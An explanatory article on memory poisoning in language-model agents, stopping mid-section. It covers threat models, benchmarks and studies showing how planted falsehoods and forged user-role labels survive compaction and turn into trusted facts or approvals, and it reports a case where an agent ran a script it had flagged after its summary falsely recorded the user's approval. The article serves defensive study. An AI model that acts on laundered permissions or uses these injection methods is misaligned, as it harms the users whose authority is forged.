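# False Content in Language Model Memory Summaries: Robustness and Recovery

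## How does a language model summarise its past, and who can put falsehoods into it?

A memory summary is a text that a language model writes about past interactions and later reads instead of the interactions themselves. Many assistants and coding agents depend on one because a language model retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding software has to include in each call's input everything the model should take into account. If the summary contains a false statement, the software includes that each time too. Security researchers call it memory poisoning when someone deliberately plants such a statement to affect later behaviour.

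### Why systems summarise

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and the larger windows of 2026 hold around a million. An agent (a program that repeatedly calls a model and carries out the actions it requests, such as opening files or running tests) can fill a window that size in one long task. Answers also get worse as the input grows, even before it reaches the limit.

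Deployed agents carry their last summary forward and build the next one on top of it. They often keep the full transcript on disk and could in principle summarise all of it afresh before each reply, but that would be slow and expensive. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate that with 800,000 tokens of history and a summary of 100,000 tokens, one query to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would cost about $13, and generating the summary alone would take about 26 minutes.

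The other reason is continuity, since a new session starts with an empty window. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory that tries again on Monday the same fix that broke the build on Friday.

Both needs lead to the same recursion:

$$S_t = f(S_{t-1}, X_t)$$

$S_t$ is the memory summary after cycle $t$, where a cycle is one round in which new interactions arrive and the model updates the summary. $X_t$ is the new material: the user's messages, the model's replies, and tool outputs, including web pages. $f$ is the model given a summarising prompt. Du's general version has the same form but takes more inputs (the agent's actions, feedback from the environment, and any reward signal).

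After three cycles, the summary is $S_3 = f(f(f(S_0, X_1), X_2), X_3)$. The first cycle's text reaches the third only through what $S_1$ and $S_2$ kept of it. The process also has a feedback loop, because the model reads $S_{t-1}$ while it works and that summary's contents affect what ends up in $X_t$. Du concludes that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps.

### Three forms of memory summary

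Compaction happens mid-task, when the context window is filling up. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Compaction* gives a default trigger of 150,000 input tokens. At that point the model writes a summary, and on later requests the API drops everything before the summary. A newer Anthropic page, *Compaction overview*, also describes a way to keep the last few turns word for word and summarise only the older ones.

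The default prompt in Anthropic's documentation is a short instruction to include anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state, next steps and lessons so far, because the raw history may be unavailable later. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a longer prompt from experiments with the open-source coding agent OpenCode. It covers completed work, work in progress, the files involved, remaining tasks, the main technical decisions and the reasons for them, and any user preferences or restrictions that should persist. Neither prompt has a line for provenance, the record of where each item came from.

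A second kind of system summarises a session only after it is over. One example is Amazon Bedrock Agents, which Amazon has since renamed "Classic" and closed to new customers. According to AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*, a model summarises each session in the background after it ends or times out. The service stores the summary under an identifier for that user and loads it into later sessions for up to 365 days. According to *When AI Remembers Too Much*, a 2025 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, under the default prompt the model extracts the user's goals and the assistant's actions. The summary then becomes part of the agent's system instructions, where developers normally put standing instructions.

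The third form extracts notes from many sessions and merges them later. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an optional feature that does this, which is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it carries over stable preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and known pitfalls. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Memories*, explains that once a session has been idle for six hours (the default), a small model condenses it into raw notes and a short summary. When there are enough notes, a second agent merges them into one memory file and writes a summary of that file, which later sessions receive in their system prompt. Mem0, a separate memory manager that developers can attach to an assistant, also consolidates memories later. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) points out that this delay weakens security, because the hostile text is already in the material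 the manager processes by the time it runs.

### One assistant, three cycles

In this invented example, an assistant helps Ines, the secretary of a community choir, arrange a concert. The table shows three cycles of its work, once with honest input and once with a single false sentence in a web page. In the second version, someone who wants the Lido Rooms to get the booking has written in a local venue guide that the Corn Hall will be shut for repairs throughout May, when it will in fact be open.

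| Cycle | What the model reads | Summary afterwards, honest page | Summary afterwards, false sentence in page | Text the system then discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines's messages | Concert 14 May. Budget €900. About 180 guests. Ask Ines before any payment. | The same | Her messages, including a remark that last year's hall was cold |
| 2 | Summary 1, a request for a venue, the venue guide | As before, plus: Corn Hall, 200 seats, €600, first choice. Lido Rooms, €850, reserve. | As before, plus: Corn Hall shut for repairs in May. Lido Rooms, 220 seats, €850, first choice. | The request and the whole guide |
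| 3 | Summary 2, a request for a poster | As before, plus: poster drafted, venue Corn Hall. | As before, plus: poster drafted, venue Lido Rooms. | The request and the drafting |

Cycle 3 is a clean cycle in both runs, meaning its new input contains nothing an attacker planted. The model still works from the falsehood because it is in summary 2 and the guide is gone. The model could fetch the guide again or look up the hall's own site, but nothing in the summary gives it a reason to.

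The damage has also spread. If a later update drops the line about repairs as stale, the poster and the line recording it will still give the wrong hall, even though neither contains the sentence that the attacker wrote.

The table shows one possible outcome. In cycle 2 the model might instead have left the closure out, or attributed it to a venue guide, which would have given the model reason to treat it with some care in the next cycle. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) therefore distinguishes survival, where the false content is still there however it is attributed, from laundering, where the signs that it came from an untrusted source are gone.

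### What an outsider can reach

Pulipaka and colleagues' threat model, which sets out what an attacker can and cannot do, gives the attacker very little access. The attacker cannot see or change the model's weights, the system prompt, the software that writes and retrieves memories, or the contents of the memory, and takes no part in the later session where the memory has its effect. The user's input is a pair $(q, d)$, a query and some attached context, and the attacker can influence only $d$. That context can still include web pages, shared documents, emails, code repositories and transcripts.

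Unit 42's demonstration fits this description. The researchers built a travel-booking chatbot on Bedrock Agents and played an attacker who persuades a user to give the bot a link. The attacker controlled only one part of the summariser's input, the text of the fetched page, but this was enough to get instructions into the stored summary. The researchers ran the test without Bedrock's optional filters, and Amazon replied that switching on the filter for prompt attacks gives effective protection. The demonstration shows that the attack can work in a minimally protected setup, but the researchers did not measure how often it would succeed in a protected one.

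How hard it is to get control of $d$ depends on where the attacker stands. Dabirsiaghi compares three positions around a coding agent:

- A member of the team can edit the onboarding document that the agent reads, but needs commit access to the repository.
- Anyone on the web can publish a troubleshooting page. They then have to get the agent onto it, through a bad search result for example.
- The author of a software package can put text in its documentation, and it suffices that the victim's project depends on that package indirectly.

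Dabirsiaghi argues that a package author has reason to use the last method rather than ship malicious code, because scanners and signatures check the code but no tool checks the documentation.

Other research assumes that the attacker has more access or a different kind of access. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) sort published attacks by the attacker's access, from writing records straight into the store, through only sending the agent queries, to only altering a web page that the agent happens to visit. They warn that success rates from these settings are not directly comparable. The outsider who controls one document is the weakest of these attackers, or close to it, which makes this attack the most worrying when it works.

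### Planted falsehoods and the model's own mistakes

Summaries also go wrong without an attacker. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first compaction summary omitted about one of the three rules, even though the prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Repeated summarising loses more. Models also add errors. Lin and colleagues note that even a legitimate summariser can turn a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact.

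An attacker chooses a planted falsehood for its consequences and can word it to look important, whereas the model's own errors mostly come from what it treats as unimportant for continuing the task. Making the summariser more faithful reduces its own mistakes but may also make it copy planted sentences more reliably. Dabirsiaghi makes this point about forged user messages, which can succeed because the summariser accurately records what looks like a user's instruction.

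The two can also combine. If Ines's summary has lost the line about asking her before any payment, a planted line that permits payments no longer contradicts anything else in it.

### Facts, preferences and permissions

What an attacker gains depends on the kind of claim. The closure of the Corn Hall is a false fact about the world, which the assistant could in principle check against another source.

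A false preference is a claim about the user. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a marketing page that gets an assistant to store the claim that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, which then biases later shopping advice. Only the user can say whether this is true, and the user may never see the stored claim.

A false permission is a record in memory of an approval that the user never gave. For Ines, it might be that deposits under €200 need no confirmation. In Dabirsiaghi's experiments, it is a standing approval to run a command, and a coding agent that accepts it executes the attacker's code with the developer's access rights. This is the most dangerous of the three types because it removes the confirmation step at which a person would have noticed the problem. Unlike a false fact, a false permission can be checked against what the user actually typed, provided the system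 has kept those messages.

The line between preference and permission is blurry. Another example from Pulipaka and colleagues is a memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular outside address. It is worded as a preference but works as standing permission to send data out.

### Written, read back, acted on

Planted content has to pass three stages before it does harm. The model must write it into memory. A later call must read it back. The model must then act on it, in an answer or through a tool. Pulipaka and colleagues call these injection, retrieval and adversarial usage, and measure each separately. The chance of the whole chain is a product:

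$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{read back} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{read back})$$

Made-up success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 for the three stages multiply to 0.27, so only about one attempt in four would succeed even if the headline figure for the last stage were 60%. Lin and colleagues warn that the rates for later use in *Hidden in Memory* are also conditional on the earlier stages.

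The likelihood of the middle stage, reading back, differs across the three forms of memory. An assistant with a large store retrieves only the entries that seem relevant to the current query, so a planted entry may sit unread for months. After compaction, the model reads the entire summary on every call, as it does with the summary file that Codex loads. In both cases, the model is almost certain to read the planted content as long as it survives the next rewrite.

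Results conflict on the first stage, getting false content into memory. *Bad Memory in Agents* tested Claude Code and Codex and found it hard to use untrusted outside content to make an agent overwrite its own memory files, though malicious text already in those files worked reliably in current and future sessions. Pulipaka and colleagues easily got fabricated memories into several assistants. The systems differ in what writes memories and what triggers the writing, so a low rate of false writes in one design is poor evidence about another.

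## How is a memory summary tested with false content?

Researchers disagree about how easily false content gets into memory, partly because they plant it in different places and measure success differently. A controlled experiment can separate these factors. The researcher runs the same history twice, adds one false statement to one of the runs, and compares the two summaries and what the model does with them at every cycle.

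"Adversarial summary injection" describes this procedure but is not an established name. *ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a close term, "adversarial memory injection attack". Its formal definition also compares a model's answers to the same question, first with a clean set of memories and then with entries added by an attacker, to see whether a right answer becomes wrong.

### Two runs that differ in one place

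The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run some cycles of ordinary work, so that the memory already holds correct material.
2. Copy the memory, so that two runs (called arms) continue from the same point.
3. In a chosen cycle $k$, add the false content to one arm. The clean arm gets the same messages and documents without it.
4. Continue both arms with the same clean cycles.
5. After every cycle, inspect both summaries and give both arms the same test task.

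With $p$ for the planted content, the arms separate in cycle $k$:

$$S_k^{\text{inj}} = f(S_{k-1}, X_k + p), \qquad S_k^{\text{clean}} = f(S_{k-1}, X_k)$$

Summaries lose material even without an attacker, as when Salle and colleagues' agents lost their rules. Only by comparing against the clean arm, which has no planted sentence, can we tell how much of a later loss the planted sentence caused.

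The feedback loop through the model's replies makes it hard to keep the arms identical apart from the false content. A researcher can replay one fixed transcript in both arms, which isolates the summariser but removes the feedback loop. Alternatively, the researcher can fix only the user's requests and let the agent respond freely. A falsehood can then spread through the agent's work, as it would in real use, but chance differences between the arms also spread this way.

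Those chance differences arise because a model can give different outputs for the same input. Each arm therefore needs several runs, and comparing clean runs with each other shows how large a gap chance alone can produce. The test task should run on a throwaway copy of the memory so that the question and its answer do not become input to the next cycle.

These tests require a lot of computation. Twenty runs per arm over six cycles take 240 memory updates and 240 test tasks. Finding out which of several memories caused a change requires even more. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes replaying a run with one memory left out each time, which takes $K$ replays for $K$ retrieved memories.

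### Where the false content goes in

The most realistic place to insert false content is the summariser's input (a web page, an email or a tool result). An outsider can usually reach only this input, and inserting the content there tests the whole process of writing the summary, reading it back and acting on it. However, this is an inefficient way to study the later steps. If the summariser drops the false sentence in 95 of 100 runs, only five are left for studying what happens next. Those five may also be unrepresentative, since a sentence that gets past the summariser may be one that models are unusually likely to accept as true.

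A researcher can instead write the falsehood into the finished summary and let the cycles continue. Every run then starts with the falsehood in wording the researcher controls, so the researcher can vary only the attribution ("the guide says the hall is shut" against "the hall is shut") and measure the difference. But this method doesn't test whether the summariser would have written the sentence at all, so any rate of harmful behaviour it produces applies only to cases where the falsehood has entered the summary. The edited sentence may also be blunter than anything the summariser would write.

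Where a system keeps many separate notes, a third method is to place a false entry directly in the store. This tests whether queries retrieve the false entry ahead of honest ones. It also bypasses the component that writes memories. That component affects the result even when it lets the content through, because it rewrites what it stores. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured this effect with four published attacks on four open-source memory systems. Later queries retrieved the hostile text 93.1% of the time when it was put straight into the store, and 77.9% of the time when the memory writer had processed it first.

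*Bad Memory in Agents* reports that it is difficult to get text into the memory files from outside. A test that only planted finished entries would not have shown this difficulty either.

### What to measure, worked by hand

Survival and attribution come from reading the summary, and the effect on behaviour comes from the test task. If $a_t$ is the number of runs, out of $n$ in each arm, that give the attacker's preferred result after cycle $t$, the deviation from the clean arm is

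$$D_t = \frac{a_t^{\text{inj}} - a_t^{\text{clean}}}{n}$$

The peak deviation is the largest $D_t$ from cycle $k$ onwards. Recovery time is the number of clean cycles until $D_t$ falls to a preset tolerance $\varepsilon$ and stays there for the rest of the test. Loss of correct content is the number of true facts present in the clean arm's summary but missing from the other arm's summary.

This example returns to Ines's concert, with invented numbers. The memory includes both halls after cycle 1. A researcher plants the sentence about repairs in cycle 2 and adds no false content in cycles 3 to 6. Each arm has 20 runs. After every cycle, the researcher asks the model which hall to book and checks the summary for ten correct facts.

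| Cycle | Injected runs with the false sentence | Of these, still naming the guide as source | Answer "Lido Rooms": injected arm | Answer "Lido Rooms": clean arm | Deviation | Average correct facts: injected / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 2 | 1 | 5 points | 10 / 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 30 points | 9 / 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 13 | 1 | 60 points | 9 / 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 45 points | 8 / 9 |
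| 5 | 0 | – | 6 | 1 | 25 points | 8 / 9 |
| 6 | 0 | – | 3 | 2 | 5 points | 7 / 9 |

No false content has been planted yet in cycle 1, so the 5-point gap there is due to chance. A tolerance below 5 points would therefore be meaningless. With a tolerance of 10 points, the recovery time is four clean cycles.

The effect peaks in cycle 3, one cycle after the injection. Almost as many summaries contain the false sentence as before, but most no longer attribute it to the guide, and the assistant is now more likely to treat it as true. By cycle 5 the sentence is gone from every summary, yet six runs still recommend the Lido Rooms because lines such as "venue: Lido Rooms" remain. In cycle 6 the answers are back to normal, but the injected arm is still missing two more correct facts than the clean arm. If one of them is the rule about asking Ines before any payment, the memory still has a fault that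 the venue question doesn't detect.

A researcher who took one measurement could have reported an effect of 30 points, 60 points or almost nothing, depending on the cycle.

### MPBench: one write and one later session

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. Each case places one hostile text in material that an agent reads during a task, such as a file, an email or a web page. After the session, a language model judge searches the agent's memory for the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. The agent receives a related request in a later session, and a judge decides whether its response reflects the instruction.

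The cases cover four ways in which an agent comes to write memories:

- An explicit instruction in the text tells it to remember something.
- A standing policy in its system prompt tells it to save useful information.
- Compaction condenses the history into memory.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw does not support the last of the four.

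The headline figure is an average attack success rate of 50.46%, but "success" here means only that the agent wrote the planted instruction into memory. The second measure, RSR, stands for retrieval success rate and goes further than its name suggests:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the later response reflects the planted instruction}}{\text{cases where the agent wrote it to memory}}$$

The average RSR is 41.05%. Both averages combine two agents with very different results. HERMES wrote the planted instruction in 66.67% of cases and later followed it in 64.70% of those. The figures for OpenClaw are 34.25% and 17.40%. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives the share of attempts in which the agent both wrote the instruction and later followed it, about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

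Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the design of the two harnesses. HERMES saves information more freely, compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, and loads the saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to call a search tool. The same model's vulnerability to memory poisoning differs by a factor of about eight between the two, so it is hard to describe that vulnerability without naming the harness.

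How often false content gets into memory also depends on the kind of content. Attacks on compaction got into memory in 45.10% of OpenClaw cases and 85.17% of HERMES cases. For false information presented as ordinary fact, the closest match to the Corn Hall sentence, the rates were 8.33% and 64.50%. Such text is also hard to filter out. Of four existing detectors for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a model's input), the one with the best overall balance caught 84.44% of attacks with recognisable command wording or triggers, but 42.50% of attacks without them.

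MPBench checks only one later session, so it cannot measure a peak or a recovery time. In its email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the agent receives the hostile text in a labelled block that it has been told to treat as untrusted, whereas a deployed agent would fetch the text with a tool. The label may well make the agent more careful than usual.

### MemoryDojo: following the content through later tasks

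Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) come closer to the full procedure in *MemoryDojo*. Their benchmark has 155 sequences of three to 60 task sessions, drawn from office work, travel, banking and Slack. They append a hostile instruction to a single tool result, usually in the first session. The agent then continues with ordinary tasks, starting each session with a fresh context window that carries over only what its memory system supplies.

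The comparison covered five open-source memory systems. The table gives results for the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work. In these tests, the agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, and the attack text was not tuned to the memory system.

| System | What it stores | Runs in which planted content was written | Later sessions in which it was read back | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Runs with at least one such task |
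|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | Session records and a graph of facts | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | An always-visible core text, plus archives | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full session records | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

In four of the systems, planted content almost always got into the store, so a test of storage alone would have found them equally vulnerable. They differ much more in what they retrieve. Graphiti stores whole sessions but returns only facts extracted from them. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store held the hostile text intact, but the returned facts omitted it. Even after retrieving planted content, the agent acted on it only about a quarter of the time, and 14% of the time with Mem0.

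The last two columns measure different things. They are nearly equal for Letta, which suggests that the attack took hold in few runs but recurred on most of the tasks in those runs. With A-MEM, the attack reached more runs but was more intermittent. The last column is more relevant to a user worried about a single fraudulent payment.

Yang and colleagues also trace whether planted content spreads to other memory entries. They compare the memory before and after the attack to identify the entries where the content was first planted, then check whether later sessions read it from those entries or from others. In 18% to 40% of the sessions that read back planted content, depending on the system, at least some of it came from other entries.

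The benchmark has gaps as a test of memory summaries. Its judge labels planted content as exact, transformed or fragmentary but does not record whether the content still carries a sign of its source, so the benchmark cannot detect laundering. The software also keeps retrieved memories out of the record it writes after each session, to stop old content from being copied forward. But in a summary that is rewritten every cycle, content normally survives by being copied forward. Letta's core text is the benchmark's closest equivalent to such a summary.

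Yang and colleagues compared poisoned runs with unpoisoned ones to measure ordinary performance. Recall of earlier, honest conversations got worse with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, and did not change significantly with the other two systems. For the attacker's goals, they counted how often the agent fulfilled them, without this comparison. The count is reliable for a transfer to the attacker's bank account, which an unpoisoned agent would hardly ever make. But one of the travel goals is a favourable recommendation of a particular hotel, which an unpoisoned agent might give anyway.

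Readers who know MPBench can misread the abbreviations in *MemoryDojo*. In *MemoryDojo*, RSR is the share of later sessions in which the memory system returns planted content, whether or not the agent acts on it. The attack success rate covers only the session in which the content arrives.

### Effects that arrive late

A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. Their study was published in *IEEE Access*, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026). The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering (the content does nothing until a particular cue appears) and slow drift.

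In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, the Regina researcher explains that slow-drift and backdoor attacks could get past checks that looked at one step at a time, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. In some attacks, behaviour looked worse, then better, before the attack finally developed. A recovery time should therefore require the deviation to stay low, not just to dip once. The attacks were constructed for the study, so they show that such delays can happen but not how common they are.

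Harm can be delayed when it depends on a combination. Gao (2026) found in *MemPoison* that checks made when records are written let through records that look harmless and do damage only when the system retrieves them together or when a trigger appears. Inspecting a single record in its own cycle would not reveal this.

The choice of test task can hide an effect, just as the choice of cycle can. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of agent actions, the assistants retrieved a planted memory for 94–98% of later requests close to the attacker's goal but only 13–18% of distant ones. A researcher who asks Ines's assistant only about posters may mistakenly conclude that it has recovered, because none of those requests involve halls.

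The closest result to a recovery curve in *MemoryDojo* comes from the sequences that mix different kinds of work. In four of the five systems, the agent acts on the planted content less often as sessions pass. With Letta, the rate stays at around 15%. Data on later sessions is limited because only six of the 31 sequences continue for more than 30 sessions after the attack, although each was run with four different attacker goals. Neither benchmark reports a recovery time or tests repair, though *MemSecBench* (2026) does test repair.

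### Short histories, few runs and attackers who do not adapt

If the memory is empty when an attack is tested, the false content does not have to compete with other entries. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, similarly criticise a well-known earlier attack because its success rates, over 95% for injection and 70% for the final effect, came from tests under idealised conditions.

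In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues repeated the mixed-work sequences after filling the memory with an average of 48 honest conversations. The share of later tasks on which the agent acted on the planted content fell in every system, and with Letta it fell from 14% to zero. With Memora, however, 45% of runs still had at least one affected task.

The injection cycle also affects the results, and its effect differs between memory systems. When Yang and colleagues moved a tuned attack from the first session to the middle of the sequence, the rate for Letta fell from 46% to 7%, while Mem0's rose from 21% to 25%. A ranking of memory systems based on one injection point may therefore not hold for another.

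Small samples make recovery times especially unreliable. With 20 runs per arm and rates near one half, the standard error of the difference between the arms is about 16 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes 200 runs per arm. In the invented table, the true gap could be below 10 points in cycle 5, where the measured gap is 25, or above 10 points in cycle 6, where the measured gap is 5. The measured recovery time is four cycles, but the true one could easily be three, or longer than the test.

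Judging is another weak point, because a model that misses a subtle distortion when it writes a memory may miss it again when it judges one. In the main *MemoryDojo* runs, GPT-5.6-Luna is the agent, the model behind the memory system and the judge of what the memory contains. Dash and colleagues had people check a random sample of their judge's decisions, and the people agreed with the judge. Actions are easier to verify than text, since a bank transfer, for example, leaves an entry in the tool log.

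Most of these weaknesses could bias a result in either direction, but a fixed attack text mainly makes a system look safer than it is. When Yang and colleagues had another model revise the attack text in response to test results, the share of later tasks affected rose in all five systems, by about 2 percentage points with Graphiti and 31 with Letta. Letta had looked safer than A-MEM and Memora before the revisions but had the highest share of the five afterward.

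## How does false content get into a summary and come to look true?

A false statement can look more credible in a memory summary than it did where the model first read it. The summary repeats the claim but omits much of what a reader would use to judge it, such as who made it, how sure they were, and whether the text around it looked suspicious. In this invented example, the summary for Ines's concert omits something different from each of three versions of the venue guide.

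| Text in the venue guide | Line in the summary | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The Corn Hall is shut for repairs throughout May. | Ines says the Corn Hall is shut in May. | The source |
| Someone told us the Corn Hall might be shut in May. | The Corn Hall is shut in May. | The doubt |
| Anyone who says the Corn Hall is open in May is a LIAR!!! | Corn Hall shut in May, though some dispute this. | The tone that made the guide look unreliable |

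The line that credits Ines is the most harmful of these, because the assistant has little reason to question what its own user told it.

### When the source disappears

An agent's software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that records whether it came from the user, the model or a tool. Dabirsiaghi examined how nine coding agents handle those roles during compaction. Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue give the summariser the list with the roles as separate data. The other five (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) flatten the list by joining all the messages into one text, with a label such as "User" before each.

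After flattening, the label is ordinary text, which anyone can write. If a web page contains a line that begins with the user's label, that line looks exactly like one the user typed. None of the five agents used the standard precaution, called escaping, in which the software alters any look-alike labels before it joins the texts.

To measure the effect, Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in a tool result for all nine agents, then ran each agent's compaction prompt and message format on three frontier models, five times per model. A run counted as laundering if the summary recorded the approval as a standing instruction from the user. A language model judged this, and a model from a different family agreed with it on all 18 sampled summaries.

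| Agent | How the summariser receives roles | Summaries that credited the approval to the user |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | As labels in one text | 15 of 15 each |
| OpenHands | As labels in one text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | As labels in one text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | As separate data | 0 of 15 each |

The clean runs produced no such approvals. Zero out of 15 runs for each agent is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, but zero out of 60 for the four agents together puts the limit at about 5%. The approval often survived in the summaries of Codex and Continue as well, but there the summariser attributed it to a document the agent had read.

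Differences between the nine agents' prompts are unlikely to explain the split. Dabirsiaghi also tested Gemini CLI's prompt with a flattened conversation, which the real Gemini CLI never uses. The summariser attributed to the user 69% of the texts that carried a forged label, even though the prompt includes a rule against following instructions found in the history.

The same test compared identical words with and without the forged label. With pi's prompt, the summariser credited the planted text to the user 87% of the time with the label and 6% without it. With Gemini CLI's prompt, minus its protective rule, the rates were 79% and 28%. The label therefore accounts for most of the misattribution, but a summariser with a permissive prompt sometimes attributes unlabelled text to the user.

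### Why an accurate summariser is enough

The summariser is meant to record what the user asked for, so it records a planted line that appears to come from the user. A rule telling it to ignore instructions in the history doesn't help much, because it can record an instruction without following it. The planted line also reaches the summary when the conversation is long. In pi's case, the summary attributed the false approval to the user in all three runs at each of seven lengths, from about 2,800 tokens to about 908,000. The approval's position in the conversation made no difference either.

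In one session that Dabirsiaghi recorded in the real pi program, the agent fetched a setup guide with the forged line in it, read the script that the guide recommended, and refused to run it. It had noticed that the script came over an unencrypted connection, downloaded a program and registered the computer with an outside service. The compaction summary included all of these concerns, but also the claim that "the user has now approved running it". When the user asked what came next, the agent ran the script. In a matching session without the forged line, the summary contained an instruction not to run the script until someone had verified it.

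Dabirsiaghi also forged the agent's own words, so that the transcript appeared to contain a completed security check. This worked much less well. A summariser can compare the agent's claim that it checked a file with the tool results, and one model's summaries included a note that the results did not support the claim. A summariser cannot verify a user's approval in a similar way from the flattened text. The software could, because it still has the user's real messages, and Dabirsiaghi proposes such a check.

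Claude Opus 5 declined to summarise 10 of 18 transcripts containing the planted approval, while the GPT and GLM models declined none. A refusal keeps the falsehood out of memory but leaves the agent without a summary.

The weakness is older than these coding agents. In Unit 42's 2025 demonstration, the hostile web page included copies of the markers that separate the conversation from the instructions in Amazon's summarising prompt. The model mistook part of the page for instructions from the developer, who has even more authority than the user. In both cases the software put trusted and untrusted text into one stream and relied on markers to tell them apart, but those markers could be copied in the untrusted text.

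Dabirsiaghi's main comparison used staged conversations rather than nine complete products in normal use. It is good evidence of how the agents handle messages, but it cannot show how often real users' summaries go wrong. The planted texts were also generic, and Dabirsiaghi expects text written for a particular project to work better.

### When a remark becomes a fact

Summarisers can also change how certain a claim sounds. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with Mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations and store them as standalone sentences. In the test, a fictional employee, Alice, had permission only to view files, but a single message contained the false claim that she had become an administrator. Kwon worded the message in five ways and compared the two products with a store that saved every message word for word.

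Mem0 and LangMem both turned all five messages into unqualified statements about Alice's status. One message mentioned the promotion between a complaint about a broken coffee machine and a goodbye. Mem0 stored only that Alice became an administrator around June 19, 2026. It had worked out the date from "last Friday" in the message, which makes the stored version look more like an official record than the original remark did. LangMem stored "last week", which will be wrong if read a month later.

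The choice of model made little difference. When Kwon ran Mem0 with four different models, each turned at least four of the five messages into flat statements. The tentativeness is lost when Mem0 rewrites a message, not when it later searches its memories. Kwon could still tell tentative statements from confident ones in the numerical representation that Mem0 uses to find relevant memories.

Kwon describes the five messages as hedged, but they are mostly just casual, stating the promotion as a fact in a chatty tone. The products therefore removed the tone, the setting and any sign of who had spoken. Kwon then asked five models to decide on Alice's access requests, and these removals made a difference to only one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted no unauthorised requests when it read the original message, but relied on Mem0's version. The other four models were misled as easily by the original as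 by the rewritten fact.

A smaller test used real hedges. Zep is a memory service that stores facts as a graph and tries to reconcile new ones with old ones. Kwon gave it claims about 12 people:

- When the message said that someone was "probably" an administrator, Zep never stored this as a flat fact.
- When it reported a rumour of a promotion, Zep stored the promotion as a fact in 11 of 12 cases.
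- When it attributed the claim to someone, Zep dropped the attribution in all 12.

Zep also kept the original messages, so the doubt was still on file, but next to a confident statement that contradicted it.

The words that Zep dropped most often also protect least when they are kept. Kwon put differently worded claims directly into the prompt of the model that decides whether to grant access. A plain statement that Alice was an administrator led to unauthorised access for 81% of requests, the ceiling in this test. With "probably", the rate was zero for the two Claude models and between 24% and 40% for the other three. With "reportedly", it was still 81% for four of the five models. Most of these models are old, and the newest in the study, GPT-5.4, rarely granted access on hearsay of any kind (5%).

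An instruction to preserve the speaker's doubt reduced wrongly granted requests from 45% to 10% on hedged hearsay. The store still captured the claim each time, and statements that deserved confidence stayed confident. But the instruction cannot stop an attacker who writes a confident lie, and falsely attributing the information to the "system of record" was as effective as a plain assertion. Preserving doubt is therefore more useful against honest mistakes and clumsy attacks than against careful ones.

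Honest mistakes may well be more common. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an administrator but later lost the role. Both products updated their records when the conversation included the change, but when it happened elsewhere, they kept the old status as fact in all four sessions, with nothing to mark it as out of date. The conversations were constructed, and the study gives no estimate of how often this happens in real use.

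### When the warning signs disappear

Many systems screen text for warning signs, such as insults or phrases typical of planted instructions. A summariser that writes in calm, neutral prose removes those signs, but the original text's influence may remain.

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with hostility instead of false facts. They simulated 200 pairs of short discussions about political posts from Reddit. In each pair, the first agent to reply had instructions to be hostile in one discussion and constructive in the other. The later agents had the same neutral instructions in both. After every message, GPT-4o-mini updated a summary of up to 80 words, and the next agent read this summary and the message it was answering.

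Wang and colleagues scored all the texts with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. A common cut-off for toxic text is 0.5. Their main measure covers only those summaries that a filter with that cut-off would pass:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\big[c(v_{t+1}) \mid c(S_t) < 0.5,\ \text{hostile}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[c(v_{t+1}) \mid c(S_t) < 0.5,\ \text{constructive}\big]$$

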